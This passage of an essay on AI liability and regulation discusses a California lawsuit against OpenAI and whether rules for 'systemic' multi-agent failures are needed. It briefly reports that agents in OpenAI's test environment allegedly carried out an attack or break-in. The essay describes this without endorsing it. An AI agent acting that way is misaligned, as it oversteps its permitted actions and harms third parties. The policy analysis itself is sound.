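The state wants the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices, return the money and profits obtained through them, and each pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting violations differently, for example by the number of misled customers, could produce a far larger sum. Even so, court orders that change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the penalties.

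The case was still at an early stage on 23 November, when The News International published *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which covers Bonta's public explanation of the suit. No ruling had been reported by then, so the claims are still allegations. The court might decide the case on OpenAI's statements about its safety practices without settling whether the attack was foreseeable.

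Even a clear ruling on foreseeability would leave the harder liability questions open. OpenAI governed all the agents and their environment, so the state doesn't have to divide responsibility among several operators. A court could hold the company responsible for the whole group without deciding which agent caused the attack. It could not use that reasoning to divide responsibility between two retailers whose pricing agents both followed their rules.

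### Should regulators use a systemic category?

Some people favour special rules for systemic failures because there are limits to what one company can do. Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, and say their recommended controls depend partly on agent identity standards. They leave policy recommendations to others, but their analysis supports the case for shared infrastructure, since a company can't create a widely accepted identity standard alone.

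Some politicians also want more active public oversight. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the "wait-and-see approach" of the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which it said exposed the public to "potential serious harm". Computer Weekly reports that the two authorities agreed in April to take steps in response. The committee's argument is strongest for common-cause failures, because a bank can't see how many competitors depend on the same model.

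The case for limiting supplier concentration is less straightforward. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned of the risks of frontier AI and, according to the Financial Stability Board's summary, also called for resilience among critical third-party providers. A cap on a supplier's market share would be a much stronger measure. It would reduce the number of firms that one outage or faulty update could reach, but it might force some firms to use a worse model. It would also do little about mistakes that different suppliers' models share.

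One objection is that "systemic" is too vague for a legal duty. A company can't reliably comply if it doesn't know when the duty applies, and Karathanasis's criticism of the AI Act's definition suggests that companies might not know. Supporters can reply that lawmakers could use measurable triggers, such as the number of firms affected by one update. But firms could then try to stay just below the threshold, a danger the IMF, BIS and FSB identified when considering systemic importance in finance.

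Another objection is that a systemic label may excuse individual firms. Bonta makes a version of this argument in the complaint, contrasting "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI with OpenAI's own decisions about testing. If people describe a break-in as the unpredictable behaviour of a swarm, they may overlook the staff who could have stopped the test. The best reply is that responsibility for the system can add to responsibility for each agent, as Reid and colleagues recommend. A rule would have to make this explicit, because a company in trouble has a strong incentive to blame the rest of its industry.

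Critics can also argue that new rules would duplicate existing ones, especially in finance. DORA already requires EU financial firms to assess their dependence on technology suppliers, and lets European authorities oversee the most critical suppliers. British regulators have likewise relied on rules that apply to any technology. International firms benefit from avoiding overlaps, and GFMA (2026), a global association of financial firms, praised the FSB for promoting a "globally consistent and coordinated approach". Breeden answers that these frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", so authorities must keep asking whether they are sufficient. That supports adjusting the existing rules before creating separate ones for agents.

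The objections are strongest against a general duty to prevent "systemic failure", because different people need to act on cascades, common-cause failures and emergent failures. When a cascade stays inside one company, that company can stop it, and ordinary duties of care may be enough. Only a market operator or public authority may be able to stop agents at many firms from reacting to each other.

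Common-cause failures offer the best case for a new duty, and that duty could be quite narrow. For example, lawmakers could require a model supplier to tell a regulator within five days of learning that one update has caused failures at 20 or more customers. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the rule would not need to define "systemic", and each customer would remain responsible for how it used the model.
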